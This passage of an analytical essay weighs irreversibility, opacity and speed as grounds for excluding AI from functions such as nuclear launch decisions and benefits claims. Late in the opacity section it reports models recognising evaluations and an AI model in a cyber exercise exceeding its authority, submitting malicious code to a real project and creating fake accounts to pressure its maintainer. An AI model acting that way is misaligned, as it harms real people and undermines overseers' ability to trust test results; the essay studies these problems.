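The loss from a Russian nuclear strike would be enormous, so even a small probability that Russia would carry out its threat would be enough to deter Britain. The threat fails because that probability is close to zero. Britain could strike back, so a Russian leader who carried out the threat would risk Russia's destruction, and would also break a norm against nuclear use that has held since 1945. A machine that launches automatically when British troops arrive would make a strike more likely because the leader could no longer back out at that point.

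Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on members of the British parliament and the general public, using an Estonian scenario of this kind. Respondents found the threat more credible and were more willing to back down when Russia had automated it. But the survey measured reactions to a hypothetical crisis, and real ministers would have intelligence reports, allies and weeks of argument to consider. They would also have to believe that the machine existed and that nobody in Moscow could switch it off, whereas the scenario told respondents that the threat was automated.

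Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued in War on the Rocks that the United States needs its own "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically, to deter an attack on Washington. Such a system could in principle calm a crisis, since a leader who is sure of retaliation has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a sensor error during a communications failure could then start a nuclear war.

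These arguments identify a motive for breaking the pledges. If automation had no military use, states would give up nothing by promising not to automate, and the promise would achieve little. The case for a categorical exclusion is stronger if Schwartz and Horowitz are right, because the better an automated threat works, the more states will want one. The objection to an automated threat then cannot be that the machine is unreliable, since a perfectly reliable one would make the threat more frightening, much as more effective manipulation makes the AI Act's ban on manipulation more necessary.

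### What one state could verify about another

The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control of each other's nuclear weapons. A state can observe another's missile fields, submarine bases, command aircraft, radio traffic, exercises and missile tests, and can read its budgets and doctrine if they are public. None of this shows whether a person or a program assessed a warning, because the message that reaches the leader looks the same either way.

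Arms control has met similar difficulties before. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a complete nuclear test ban differed only in the number of on-site inspections allowed each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union would accept three. Inspections mattered because distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

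Software in a command system is harder to inspect than a test site. An inspector would need to read some of a state's most secret code, and what the inspector learned could help an adversary attack the system. The state could also install different software the next day. A physical barrier would be easier to demonstrate. If a launch required a person to turn a mechanical switch that no computer could operate, inspectors could look at the switch without seeing any code. They could not rule out a hidden bypass, but such a switch is probably the closest thing to a verifiable version of the "positive human actions" in section 1638. It would not help inspectors check whether AI was used for assessment or advice.

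The need for verification also varies with the step. Most leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision, since a machine that can start a war without them threatens them too. A pledge to keep humans in charge of that decision may therefore hold fairly well without inspection. A state that automated its launches to coerce others would have to reveal its breach, because a secret system cannot coerce anyone. It would then have to prove that it could not switch the system off. A retaliatory system can be kept secret, so a pledge against one depends more on verification. The Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, and Western experts learned about it only in the 1990s.

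States have good military reasons to use more AI for detection, assessment and advice, and their rivals have almost no way to see how much they use. Domestic auditors with security clearances could check how these systems work without exposing them to an adversary, but other governments would have to trust the auditors' findings.

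## Irreversibility as a reason for exclusion

Nobody can call back a nuclear missile after launch, which is perhaps the most intuitive reason for keeping AI out of the decision to use one. The same reasoning could apply to any function where mistakes are permanent. Economists formalized this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about forests and motorways. Their version supports exclusion less often than the intuition does, and usually only temporarily.

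### Permanent effects and lock-in

"Irreversible" can describe what an AI system does or the decision to rely on it. An *irreversible effect* is one that nobody can undo, such as a death. *Lock-in* occurs when an institution has given AI a function and cannot practically take it back, because the skills, staff or alternatives are gone. Either can occur without the other. An airbag that inflates at the wrong moment can injure a driver permanently, but the manufacturer can recall the model. A benefits office may let claimants appeal against every decision its software makes and still be unable to run without it.

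Taken literally, the term "irreversible" is too broad to be useful. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that all losses are irreversible because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Even an effect that is permanent in the ordinary sense may not matter much. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, does not call for special precautions. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, and it comes in degrees, since people can restore many things at some expense.

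Lock-in is easier to miss because it can happen gradually. Suppose a benefits office hands all its claims to an AI system. For the first year or two, the officials who used to decide claims could take the work back. Then some of them retire, and the office has no simple claims left to train replacements on. After ten years, hardly anyone can decide a difficult claim or recognise when the system has decided one badly. The office could still cancel the contract, but it would have too few people to do the work and might not realise that it should cancel.

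*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models this kind of loss mathematically. In the model, people's ability to deal with unfamiliar problems declines as they rely more on AI, and it collapses past a certain level of reliance. An organisation gets the immediate benefits of AI but bears only part of the harm from the lost ability, so it relies on AI more than would be best for society. The model does not show where the threshold lies in any real profession, but it gives a reason not to leave decisions about reliance entirely to the organisations that adopt AI.

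Alternatives can disappear too. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans 2024) cites research showing that military criteria influenced the choice of nuclear power technology more than safety or efficiency did. One type of AI could similarly get so far ahead that switching to a less harmful type becomes impractical. Momentum may lock in a choice even sooner. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, who thought that officials are less likely to tear down a project once they have built it, and that courts should consider this when deciding whether to halt work that began without a proper environmental study.

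### The case for waiting

The argument from irreversibility has five premises:

1. Giving AI a function may cause losses that nobody can reverse.
2. Nobody yet knows whether AI is reliable enough to avoid them.
3. People will learn more about its reliability if they wait.
4. If they keep AI out now, they can let it in later, but if they let it in now, they cannot get it out again.
5. What they would learn is worth more than what they lose by waiting.

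They should therefore exclude AI for now. The last premise depends on numbers, and two papers showed how to calculate them. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects that damage the environment. Sunstein describes their example as a redwood forest that the authorities could preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners commonly replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages and went ahead if the total was positive. Henry proved that this method approves irreversible projects too often, even when the planner is indifferent to risk.

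Suppose, for illustration, that delegating a function to AI yields a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it yields a further 20 if the system is reliable (probability 0.8) and a loss of 60 if it isn't. By the start of the second period, everyone knows whether the system is reliable.

| Choice | First period | Second period, reliable (0.8) | Second period, unreliable (0.2) | Expected total |
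|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now, with no way back | 10 | 20 | −60 | 14 |
| Wait, then decide | 0 | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| Delegate now, withdraw if unreliable | 10 | 20 | 0 | 26 |
| Never delegate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Delegating with no way back has an expected value of 10 + 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 14, so a planner who checked only that the expected value was positive would approve it. Waiting is better, because the institution gives up the initial 10 but then delegates only if the system is reliable, which is worth 0.8 × 20 = 16. If the institution could withdraw the delegation in time, it would avoid the loss and keep the initial benefit, so delegating now would be worth 10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26.

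The later gain of 20 makes no difference to the choice between waiting and delegating with no way back, because the institution gets it either way. If *b* is the immediate benefit, *q* the probability that the system is unreliable and *L* the loss in that case, waiting is better when

$$qL > b$$

Here *qL* is 12 and the immediate benefit, *b*, is 10. If *b* were 13, delegating now would be worth 17 and waiting would still be worth 16, so the institution should go ahead. The two options are worth the same when *b* is 12. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for business investment: commit only when deferring would cost more than the expected information is worth.

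Economists call the value of this information *quasi-option value*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares an institution that holds back and learns the facts before its second-period choice with one that holds back and then has to choose on averages. If *X* is the second-period result of delegating, the difference is

$$E[\max(X,0)] - \max(E[X],0) = 16 - 4 = 12$$

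The terminology varies. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses "quasi-option value" to mean the advantage of waiting over the best immediate commitment. That advantage is only 2 in this example. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two quantities are related. One is the value of learning if the institution holds back, and the other is the net value of holding back.

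The OECD also reports that few researchers have measured quasi-option value. A study of forests in Costa Rica found that this value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. Something similar may be true of AI, since people who disagree about whether to delegate a function often disagree about how large the benefits and losses would be.

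### Why permanent harm does not always mean lock-in

The calculation depends on whether the institution can withdraw the delegation, not on whether each of the system's effects is permanent. Suppose an AI system makes thousands of decisions a year and one in a thousand does permanent harm. The institution can count the first few harms and then stop using the system. Those harms reduce the benefit of delegating early, but the institution can still reverse its decision to delegate. Permanent effects remove that option only when one error, such as a mistaken nuclear launch, or one fault repeated everywhere at once, does so much damage that withdrawing the system afterwards achieves little.

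Many delegations fall between the extremes, because the institution can withdraw them at a cost. In the example, delegating now is still better than waiting if withdrawal would cost less than 50. The institution should also be willing to pay up to 10 in advance for the ability to withdraw, since this raises the value of its best choice from 16 to 26. The benefits office, for instance, could continue to give some claims to human officials, so that they keep their skills and have a basis for judging the software. Sunstein describes such precautions as buying an option. If the concern is lock-in, paying to preserve skills may be better than excluding AI.

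### Whether waiting teaches anything

Waiting has value only if the institution learns from it, as Fisher emphasises. In the example, an institution that waited and learned nothing would face the same gamble a period later, but would have missed the initial 10. Waiting would then be worth 4, compared with 14 for delegating at once.

Partial knowledge may not be worth waiting for. Suppose the institution can wait and run a test that never rejects a reliable system and catches an unreliable one with probability λ. Waiting is then worth 4 + 12λ, which exceeds 14 only if λ is above about 0.83, so a test that catches three out of four unreliable systems would not justify the delay.

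Economists disagree about whether people can learn about AI's harms by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a technology such as generative AI gradually while learning about its risks. Gans objects that they assume society learns as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Some harms may appear only in use. Researchers in a laboratory might measure how a chatbot affects a student's essay, but not how students and teachers will change their habits once everyone has a chatbot.

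In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm rises with the scale of adoption and is zero if nobody adopts. If adoption is reversible, this favours adopting faster, because regulators find the harm sooner and can respond. If adoption is irreversible, regulators who think AI is probably worth having should hold back a little in case they are wrong. Those who think it probably isn't may still have reason to allow some use, because otherwise they would never find out whether they were right.

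This suggests a small trial, and in a commentary for general readers Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments with AI. A trial's value depends on how much it reveals. Suppose the institution irreversibly delegates a tenth of the function, with benefits and losses a tenth as large. If the trial reveals for certain whether the system is reliable, it is worth 15.8, which is better than delegating everything. If it has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing an unreliable system, it is worth about 6. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, similarly concludes that for companies adopting AI, a pilot is better than waiting only if the ability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

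Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from the passage of time and from use of the technology. They assume that nobody can scale a technology back down and that the company developing it may undervalue harm to others. The rule with the best worst-case guarantee, across the private information and preferences they consider, is a limit on how fast the company may scale up, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Under their assumptions, it is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. The limit could be zero at first, but the rule is closer to a conditional permission than to a categorical exclusion.

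### A reason to wait, but seldom to ban

Never delegating is worth 0 in the example, less than any other choice. Once the institution knows the system is reliable, quasi-option value gives it no reason to refuse. If the system proves unreliable, the institution should keep it out, but a better system would reopen the question. The ground is therefore performance-based, and it supports a temporary exclusion with a plan for collecting the missing evidence.

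A temporary exclusion could still last a long time, because AI keeps changing. Tewari shows that faster expected progress can make postponing full deployment more attractive if a system installed today would capture little of the later improvement. An institution could use this reasoning every year to wait another year. But the immediate benefit it forgoes also grows as AI improves, and the institution should stop waiting once that benefit exceeds the value of further information. It could also choose a design that lets it replace the model without rebuilding everything around it.

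Sunstein describes precommitment value as another reason for a firm rule. People sometimes want to give up flexibility, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not steer towards the Sirens. A legislature that expected its successors to yield to commercial pressure might want an exclusion that was hard to repeal. This is nearly the opposite of quasi-option value, because it treats a later choice as a danger. Anyone making this argument also needs separate evidence to show why later decision-makers, who will know more about AI, would still choose worse.

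### When refusing is also irreversible

Sunstein's main objection to arguments from irreversibility is that every option may cause permanent losses. Cutting fossil fuel use may increase dependence on nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks. A court that blocks a logging road to save a forest may stop workers from removing diseased trees, and the infection could then spread.

The same is true of many functions that AI might perform. If a hospital waits a year for better evidence on a diagnostic system that would have found cancers doctors missed, nothing it does later will help the patients who died, so keeping AI out does not leave every choice open. Those deaths belong in the losses from waiting, the *b* of the formula, and could easily make *b* larger than the value of the information. Sunstein also warns that the burden of keeping options open may fall mostly on those least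 able to bear it. In medicine, these might be people who have no access to a doctor.

A defender of exclusion could reply that some losses are too large to treat this way. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) distinguishes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which rests on the value of keeping options open, from a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which calls for special precautions against worst cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) defends the second principle partly on the grounds that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count. Politicians may also put off precautions that cost money now but bring benefits much later.

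The catastrophic version matters most when nobody can assign probabilities, and the 0.8 and 0.2 in the example would be guesses. One possible rule for such cases is *maximin*, choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, applies this reasoning to AI and argues that governments should regulate it without waiting until they can quantify the risks. *Maximin* would reject delegating with no way back, since the worst outcome is −50. But the worst outcome is 0 both for waiting and for never delegating, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a permanent ban over waiting.

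*Maximin* also gives little guidance when either choice could end in catastrophe. AI in a missile warning system might raise a false alarm that starts a nuclear war, but it might also catch a false alarm that officers would have believed. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which considers AI among other problems with unknown probabilities, calls *maximin* tempting but questions whether regulators should always follow it.

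The case for excluding AI is clearer for the launch decision than for the warning system. A state gives up little by keeping the launch decision with a person, unless it wants the advantages that some strategists see in automated threats. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can run enough real crises to learn how often a system would make that mistake, so delegating the decision is a terrible gamble. Quasi-option value matters little here, because waiting may never produce the missing evidence. An exclusion on this basis could last for decades, but it would lapse if someone found a way to show that the system was safe enough.

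### Airbags, defibrillators and social scores

An airbag's control unit determines whether to inflate the bag in a fraction of a second, too quickly for the driver to approve it. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Neither action can be undone, and either can injure someone if it happens at the wrong time. These devices don't need AI to work, but an objection to irreversible effects applies to any machine that acts by itself.

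People accept airbags and defibrillators for reasons that have little to do with whether the devices' actions can be undone. A typical mistake harms one person or a few, so manufacturers can study failures across many devices and improve the design. A manufacturer can recall an airbag, and a doctor can switch off a defibrillator. Failing to act is also as permanent as acting, because a patient whose heart has stopped may die within minutes. If a carmaker replaced an airbag's control program with a neural network that performed better, anyone who wanted to prohibit the network would need a reason other than irreversibility.

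Whether AI should be excluded could depend on scale. Suppose one central AI system controlled every airbag in a country, and a single fault could inflate them all during the morning rush hour. The effect on each driver would be the same as if the fault had occurred only in that driver's car, but engineers could not learn from the first few accidents because thousands would happen at once. A regulator would have good reason to keep AI out of that central role, even if it allowed the same software in individual cars.

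A later check can also remove the need for exclusion. A city might use AI to identify dangerous buildings for demolition. Demolition is permanent, but an engineer can inspect each building beforehand and catch the AI's errors. This works only if the engineer visits each site, since signing the orders without looking would be human control in name only.

Irreversibility is not enough to justify exclusion. If it were, Weizenbaum would have been right to reject speech recognition. It is not necessary either, since the AI Act bans social scoring because it leads to unfair treatment, even though an authority can often delete a score and restore a benefit it wrongly refused.

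Irreversibility is a strong reason to exclude AI when one error could do too much damage for anyone to learn from it, nobody can catch the error before it takes effect, and keeping AI out does not risk a comparable loss. These conditions apply to particular steps more often than to whole functions. Ordering a nuclear launch meets all three, but missile detection does not clearly do so, because officers may still be able to check a warning and because refusing better detection could itself lead to war.

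## Opacity as a reason for exclusion

When an AI system's mistakes would be too harmful to learn from, an institution might try to examine how the system works instead. Often it can't, and this *opacity* is a common reason for wanting to exclude AI. The argument is that nobody should hand an important decision to something they cannot understand. Its strength depends on who cannot understand the system and why.

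### Secrecy, illiteracy and intrinsic opacity

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters and credit scoring. The first is *secrecy*, where a company or state deliberately hides how its system works. The second is *technical illiteracy*, where the workings are open to inspection but the people affected lack the training to follow them. The third, which might be called *intrinsic opacity*, comes from machine learning itself and the scale at which it operates, and it affects the designers too.

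One of Burrell's examples is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. A person might describe an 8 as two loops, one above the other. The network does not divide the task this way, so someone could print out every number in it and still not find a part that detects the upper loop.

Secrecy and technical illiteracy are not specific to AI. A bank can keep a one-page points table secret, and most borrowers could not follow an actuary's spreadsheet. The bank could solve the first problem by publishing the table, and an expert could solve the second by explaining the spreadsheet. Replacing a secret program with a loan officer who follows secret guidelines would not help the borrower. Only intrinsic opacity counts against AI as such, and only against trained systems, because a reviewer with enough time can trace a hand-written, rule-based program.

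### The French rule on algorithms that revise themselves

The clearest legal exclusion based on opacity comes from France. In 2018 a group of senators challenged a law that allowed public authorities to make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. They argued that a self-learning algorithm can change the rules it applies, so an authority might not know the rules behind its own decisions. The Constitutional Council's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* upheld this part of the law but set limits on its use.

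The key sentence, in paragraph 71, concerns algorithms that can themselves revise the rules they apply ("susceptibles de réviser eux-mêmes les règles qu'ils appliquent"). An authority may not use them as the sole basis of an individual decision "without the control and the approval of the data controller" ("sans le contrôle et la validation du responsable du traitement", translated by Marolleau, 2018). The data controller here is the authority responsible for the processing.

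The last clause makes the sentence a conditional permission. Without it, the sentence would ban self-learning algorithms from deciding alone, which is how it is easily misremembered. It is somewhat unclear whether the authority must approve each revision or the use of the algorithm as a whole, but an authority that controls and validates the changes complies on either reading. The rule also applies only when the algorithm is the sole basis for the decision, so an official may consult a self-learning algorithm and then decide, which invites nominal human control.

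The sentence also misses much of the problem, because a neural network frozen after training does not revise its rules but is just as hard to read as one that keeps learning. The Council's more general duty covers this case better. It requires the authority to master the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An authority using a large frozen network would struggle to do that today.

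The strictest limit in the decision, and the closest to a categorical exclusion, concerns secrecy. An authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, such as one about national defence. This limit applies however accurate the algorithm is, and whether it uses machine learning or a three-line formula.

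### Two secret scores in American courts

Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program that estimates how much a teacher contributes to pupils' test results, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. SAS, the company behind EVAAS, kept the program's workings secret. In 2017 a federal court ruled that the teachers' claim of a due process violation could go to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, which could be wrong through anything from a typing error to a fault in the code. The court held that SAS was entitled to its trade secrets, but that the remedy for an unfair policy built on them was to overturn the policy. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

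In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a prison sentence that a Wisconsin judge had imposed after seeing a report from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk for reoffending. He objected that he could not examine how the program weighed its factors, because its maker treated this as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court ruled that judges may use such scores, but not to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that the report must include written warnings about the program's limits.

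These cases came out differently mainly because of the role each score played. A Houston teacher could be dismissed over a score with little other support, while the Wisconsin court treated COMPAS as one consideration among several. The French limits on sole reliance make a similar distinction. It is hard to maintain, because a judge who has seen a high risk score may give it more weight than the written reasons suggest.

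Both cases were about secrecy, so neither court had to decide what to do about a system that nobody can understand. Publishing a neural network would let a teacher's expert recompute a score and catch a typing error. That would answer much of the complaint in Houston, but the teacher still wouldn't know why the score was low.

### Rudin's argument against black boxes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument against opaque models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). A *black box*, in Rudin's sense, is a model that is either secret or too complicated for people to understand. Companies often offer a second, simpler model to explain what the black box does. Rudin's argument against this practice runs roughly as follows:

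1. If the explanation always agreed with the black box, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. So an explanation that is worth having alongside the black box must sometimes be wrong about it.
3. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is the wrong one.
4. For many high-stakes decisions, a model that people can read directly is about as accurate as a black box.
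5. People should therefore use the readable model.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Rudin supports it with a model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The model predicts an arrest if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences at any age. On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Anyone who reads them can also see that they treat young men more harshly than young women, and can object.

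Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as ages and numbers of offences, and much weaker for images and free text. A language model can interpret a benefits claimant's letters and medical reports better than any short list of rules can. An office could still use a language model to extract the facts and a published rule to decide the claim. An official could check the extracted facts against the file without understanding the model, much as someone can use a proof checker to verify a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it.

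Rudin's main policy proposal is that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. Even if every step of the argument is right, it supports allowing a black box on the condition that no readable model performs as well.

### London's reply from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London replied to demands for explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and still do not fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these treatments help justifies their use. Plausible theories have also misled doctors, so even a treatment they can explain needs testing. London concludes that putting explanation ahead of accuracy could harm patients, and that regulators should instead require careful validation of each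 system for a specific use.

This is close to Moor's view that good enough performance can show competence, and it seems right but incomplete. If an opaque system finds a patient's cancer in time, the patient has little reason to wish for a more interpretable system that would have missed it. But accuracy figures can mislead in ways that inspecting the model would reveal.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project in which researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment saved many of them. Sending those patients home would have been dangerous.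 A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see.

The network's mistake would have improved its score in tests on more patients from the same hospitals. London could fairly answer that the researchers had validated a prediction, when the hospital needed to validate a treatment decision. A clinical trial of that decision might have exposed the problem, but some patients might have died as a result. Reading the rules exposed it with almost no effort or risk. Accuracy in actual use is the right standard, and a readable model makes it easier to notice when a test measures something else.

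### Human reasoning is opaque too

Excluding AI because it is opaque also seems to hold it to a higher standard than people, as John Zerilli and colleagues object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Nobody expects a judge to explain a ruling by describing neurons. Explanations that refer to beliefs and aims are accepted from humans, and Zerilli and colleagues argue that people should ask AI for the same kind.

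The reasons people give can be unreliable as well. In an experiment from the 1970s, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, without telling them the pairs were identical. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice.

An opaque model is easier to examine than a judge in one respect. A researcher can give it the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's race, and see whether the result changes. A judge given the same test would remember the earlier versions.

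There are still reasons to worry more about an opaque machine than an opaque person. People know from long experience how other people go wrong, and courts have developed procedures to deal with human error, such as appeals and panels of several judges. A fault in one model also affects every office that uses it, whereas different judges make different mistakes. These reasons justify asking for more evidence about a new kind of decision-maker, but they weaken as people gain experience with it.

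Opacity is a strong reason for exclusion only when a system cannot be tested well, which is a narrower claim than that nobody should rely on what they cannot understand. Opacity removes one way of checking a system, so the case for trusting it has to rest mostly on tests. A hospital can test a diagnostic system by comparing its answers with later biopsies, so opacity matters little there. It matters a great deal for a function like ordering a nuclear launch, where realistic tests are impossible and inspection might have been the only other source of evidence.

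### What researchers can read in current models

Interpretability researchers are trying to make inspection possible by studying what happens inside trained models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) describe one current tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. The J-lens estimates how small changes to the numbers in a middle layer would affect the model's output, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the result to translate the numbers into words. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, such a tool might show "Texas" in a middle layer before the model answers "Austin".

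The averaging is crude, and some positions add enough noise to corrupt the result. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version groups similar internal states, mostly discards the groups that translate badly, and filters out spurious words, so it recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. But a list of active concepts falls well short of the explanation the French Council requires. If "fraud" appeared on the list while a model was assessing a benefits claim, that alone would not show that suspicion of fraud caused the refusal.

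Some leading researchers have become less ambitious about explaining AI models completely. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks but now prioritizes work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind, from reverse-engineering models to solving practical problems. Regulators shouldn't expect full understanding soon, though neither change proves it is impossible.

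Another way to understand a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. That reasoning is becoming less informative because newer models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out their working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

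### Models that notice tests

If people cannot see how a model reaches its outputs, they depend on tests, and recent models often detect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a pre-release trial, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

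A model that notices a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's use of interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test shaped one of a model's choices. The model scored above the threshold for such influence in 43 percent of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema points out that the figure does not show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it changed for better or worse.

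Suppose evaluators think a model has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, meaning that it would do something harmful in one case out of 100, while a safe model never would. They run 459 tests, the number SIL 2 requires at 99 percent confidence, and see no harmful behaviour.

| How an unsafe model behaves in tests | Chance that it passes all 459 | Chance that the model is unsafe after passing |
|---|---|---|
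| The same as in use | 1% | 0.1% |
| Harmlessly in the 96% of tests it recognises | 83% | 8.5% |
| Harmlessly in every test | 100% | 10% |

If the model recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the evaluators learn nothing. If it recognises 96 percent, they would need about 11,500 tests to get the confidence that 459 should have given them. The example is deliberately pessimistic, because considering that a situation might be a test is not the same as recognising one and behaving differently. But the evaluators cannot tell from the test results alone which row of the table applies.

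Volkswagen's diesel cars showed the same problem without any machine learning. Their software detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and researchers uncovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Engineers had written that behaviour on purpose, so an inspector with access to the code could have found it. A trained model may behave differently under test without anyone having intended it, and no particular line of code contains that behaviour.

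A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though AISI (2026) found no resulting real-world harm.

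*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations that recreated the situation under investigation. In them, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour in a test, however, is weaker evidence than it looks if the model notices tests.

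Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. If two organisations with this much access to the models cannot settle the question, a benefits office or a defence ministry is unlikely to settle it.

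The risk that an AI system will recognize a test and behave differently is much less serious for some functions than for others. A small network that reads X-rays cannot recognize a test, so its results could mislead evaluators only if the test images differed from clinical ones. A benefits office can run a language model on real claims while officials decide them as usual, without using its answers, and the model would have little to distinguish this from actual use. No government can do the same for a decision to use nuclear weapons, because an exercise indistinguishable from a nuclear crisis would itself be dangerous.

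### Whether opacity is a lasting ground

Intrinsic opacity is a performance-based ground, since it would lapse if researchers learned to read models well enough or found tests that models could not distinguish from real use. Because it depends on what people know about these systems, it will not necessarily fade as AI improves. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than expected. A more capable model can therefore be harder to justify using, even if it makes fewer mistakes.

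Opacity need not be permanent, even though a complete and faithful account of a model with billions of learned numbers may be too long for anyone to follow. People rarely need a complete account. Before giving a model a particular function, they need answers to particular questions, such as whether it behaves differently when it detects a test, or whether it relies on a pattern like the one about asthma. Researchers could answer these without explaining everything else. Even perfect interpretability would not settle whether a person is still owed reasons from another human being.

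An exclusion based on opacity should therefore specify what evidence would end it. A benefits office could start collecting that evidence now, but nobody yet knows how to get it for the launch decision.

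## Speed as a reason for exclusion

The argument from speed is that AI should be excluded from a function if it would act too quickly for people to use their authority to stop it. That authority is the obvious safeguard when nobody can inspect or test an AI system well enough to trust it.

### How much time a veto needs

A veto is real only if a person can notice a problem, understand it and act before it is too late:

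$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{act}} < T$$

*T* is the time from the first sign of trouble to the last moment when stepping in would still prevent the harm.

Understanding a situation is often the slowest part of responding to it, so an institution that measures only how quickly its staff can press a button will overestimate how much control they have. In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They had about seven minutes between its take-off and the decision to fire. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system recorded it climbing.

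A high volume of decisions can also weaken human control. Suppose an official has to approve 200 of an AI system's benefits refusals in an eight-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each. If understanding a file takes 15 minutes, the official can properly check 32 of them and has only nominal control over the other 168.

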